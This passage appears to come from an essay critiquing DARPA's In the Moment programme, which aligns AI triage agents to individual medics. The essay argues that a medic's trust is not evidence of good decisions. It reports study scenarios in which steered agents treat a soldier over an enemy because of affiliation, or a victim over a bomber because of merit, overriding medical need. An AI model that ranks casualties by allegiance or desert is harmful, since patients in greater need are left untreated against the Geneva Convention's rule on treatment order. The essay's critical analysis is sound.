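*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and contrasts this with the usual emphasis on technical performance, such as error rates. The definition suits a programme about delegation, but it means an agent can gain more trust without making better decisions.

Take value of life. In Cohn and colleagues' description, a medic with a low score may treat the most critically injured patient even if fewer people survive as a result. Some made-up numbers show how this affects a matched agent. Suppose a medic has time to treat either one critically injured patient or three moderately injured ones. Treatment raises the critical patient's chance of survival from 10% to 50%, and each of the others' from 70% to 90%. The expected number of survivors is:

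- if the critical patient comes first: 0.50 + 3 × 0.70 = 2.6
- if the other three come first: 0.10 + 3 × 0.90 = 2.8

An agent matched to this medic would treat the critical patient. The medic would probably trust the agent more for making that choice, even though it saves fewer people on average. One can defend the choice by arguing that the critical patient has the most urgent need. But the medic's trust isn't evidence of whether the choice is right, since a medic who made the opposite choice would also trust an agent that agreed with them.

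Dstl argues that greater confidence in delegation could get larger groups of casualties treated sooner, which would save lives. This is plausible if medics are the bottleneck. A test would have to compare survival under an aligned agent, a baseline agent and medics working alone. McVay, Cohn, Smith and their colleagues measured trust and delegation but not survival.

The benefit also depends on whose decisions the agent copies. DARPA originally wrote of matching algorithms to trusted human decision-makers, and Dstl hopes an experienced medic's principles could guide others. In the study of trust, however, the researchers chose targets by their similarity to the participant. An inexperienced medic might trust an agent more if it shares their habits, even though patients would be better off with one modelled on a senior colleague.

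### Favouring one's own unit

Affiliation focus also raises a legal problem. The First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states explicitly that nationality does not justify priority. Another ICRC text cites Article 12 of the Convention for the rule that any distinction between the wounded must be based on their medical condition.

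The conflict appears in Adams and colleagues' scenario with the soldier and the enemy, where the rules of engagement require the medic to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. The baseline agent follows the rules and treats the enemy. The agent with a target of 90 treats the soldier, giving his closer affiliation as the reason. Treating the soldier first could be lawful if his internal injuries were more urgent than the enemy's thigh wound, but this agent did not choose him for that reason.

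Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference between patients whose injuries are comparable. The Convention doesn't permit a medic to choose by allegiance even then. The medic could break the tie by treating whoever arrived first or by drawing lots.

The same objection applies to merit focus. In Adams and colleagues' bombing scenario, the bomber has massive bleeding from an abdominal wound, while the victim has moderate bleeding from an arm. An agent with a high merit target treats the victim first. *ALIGN* (2025) gives a similar example with a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The baseline model treats the thief because his injuries are worse, while the model with a high target for moral desert treats the other person. In both cases, steering the agent overturns the order set by medical need. The Convention exists partly to keep any strong feelings a medic has about someone like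 the bomber out of treatment decisions.

The programme does not appear to have answered this objection directly. It has ethical and legal advisers, and measuring an attribute does not mean approving of it. Researchers need to know whether medics favour their own unit before they can stop an agent from copying that preference. Cohn and colleagues come closest to a reply, warning that matching an agent to one person can amplify that person's biases. For example, an agent might give low priority to severely disabled patients because its user cares strongly about quality of life. They want personalisation to stay within ethical limits and military doctrine.

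An agent could respect such limits by first sorting patients with an established protocol. Kitware's *2025 Military Health System Research Symposium (MHSRS)* (2025) reports that language models assigned triage tags with over 90% accuracy under START and two other protocols, using a dataset of more than 10,000 synthetic casualties. The agent could then match the medic on whether to search or stay and how much personal risk to accept. It would ignore patients' merit and affiliation, whatever the medic's own scores on those attributes.

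By the programme's own reasoning, this restriction would reduce trust somewhat. A medic who strongly favours the unit would find the lawful agent less like themselves and might be less willing to delegate to it. McVay and colleagues' slides do not break down trust or delegation by attribute, so they can't show how much of the medics' preference for aligned agents would remain.
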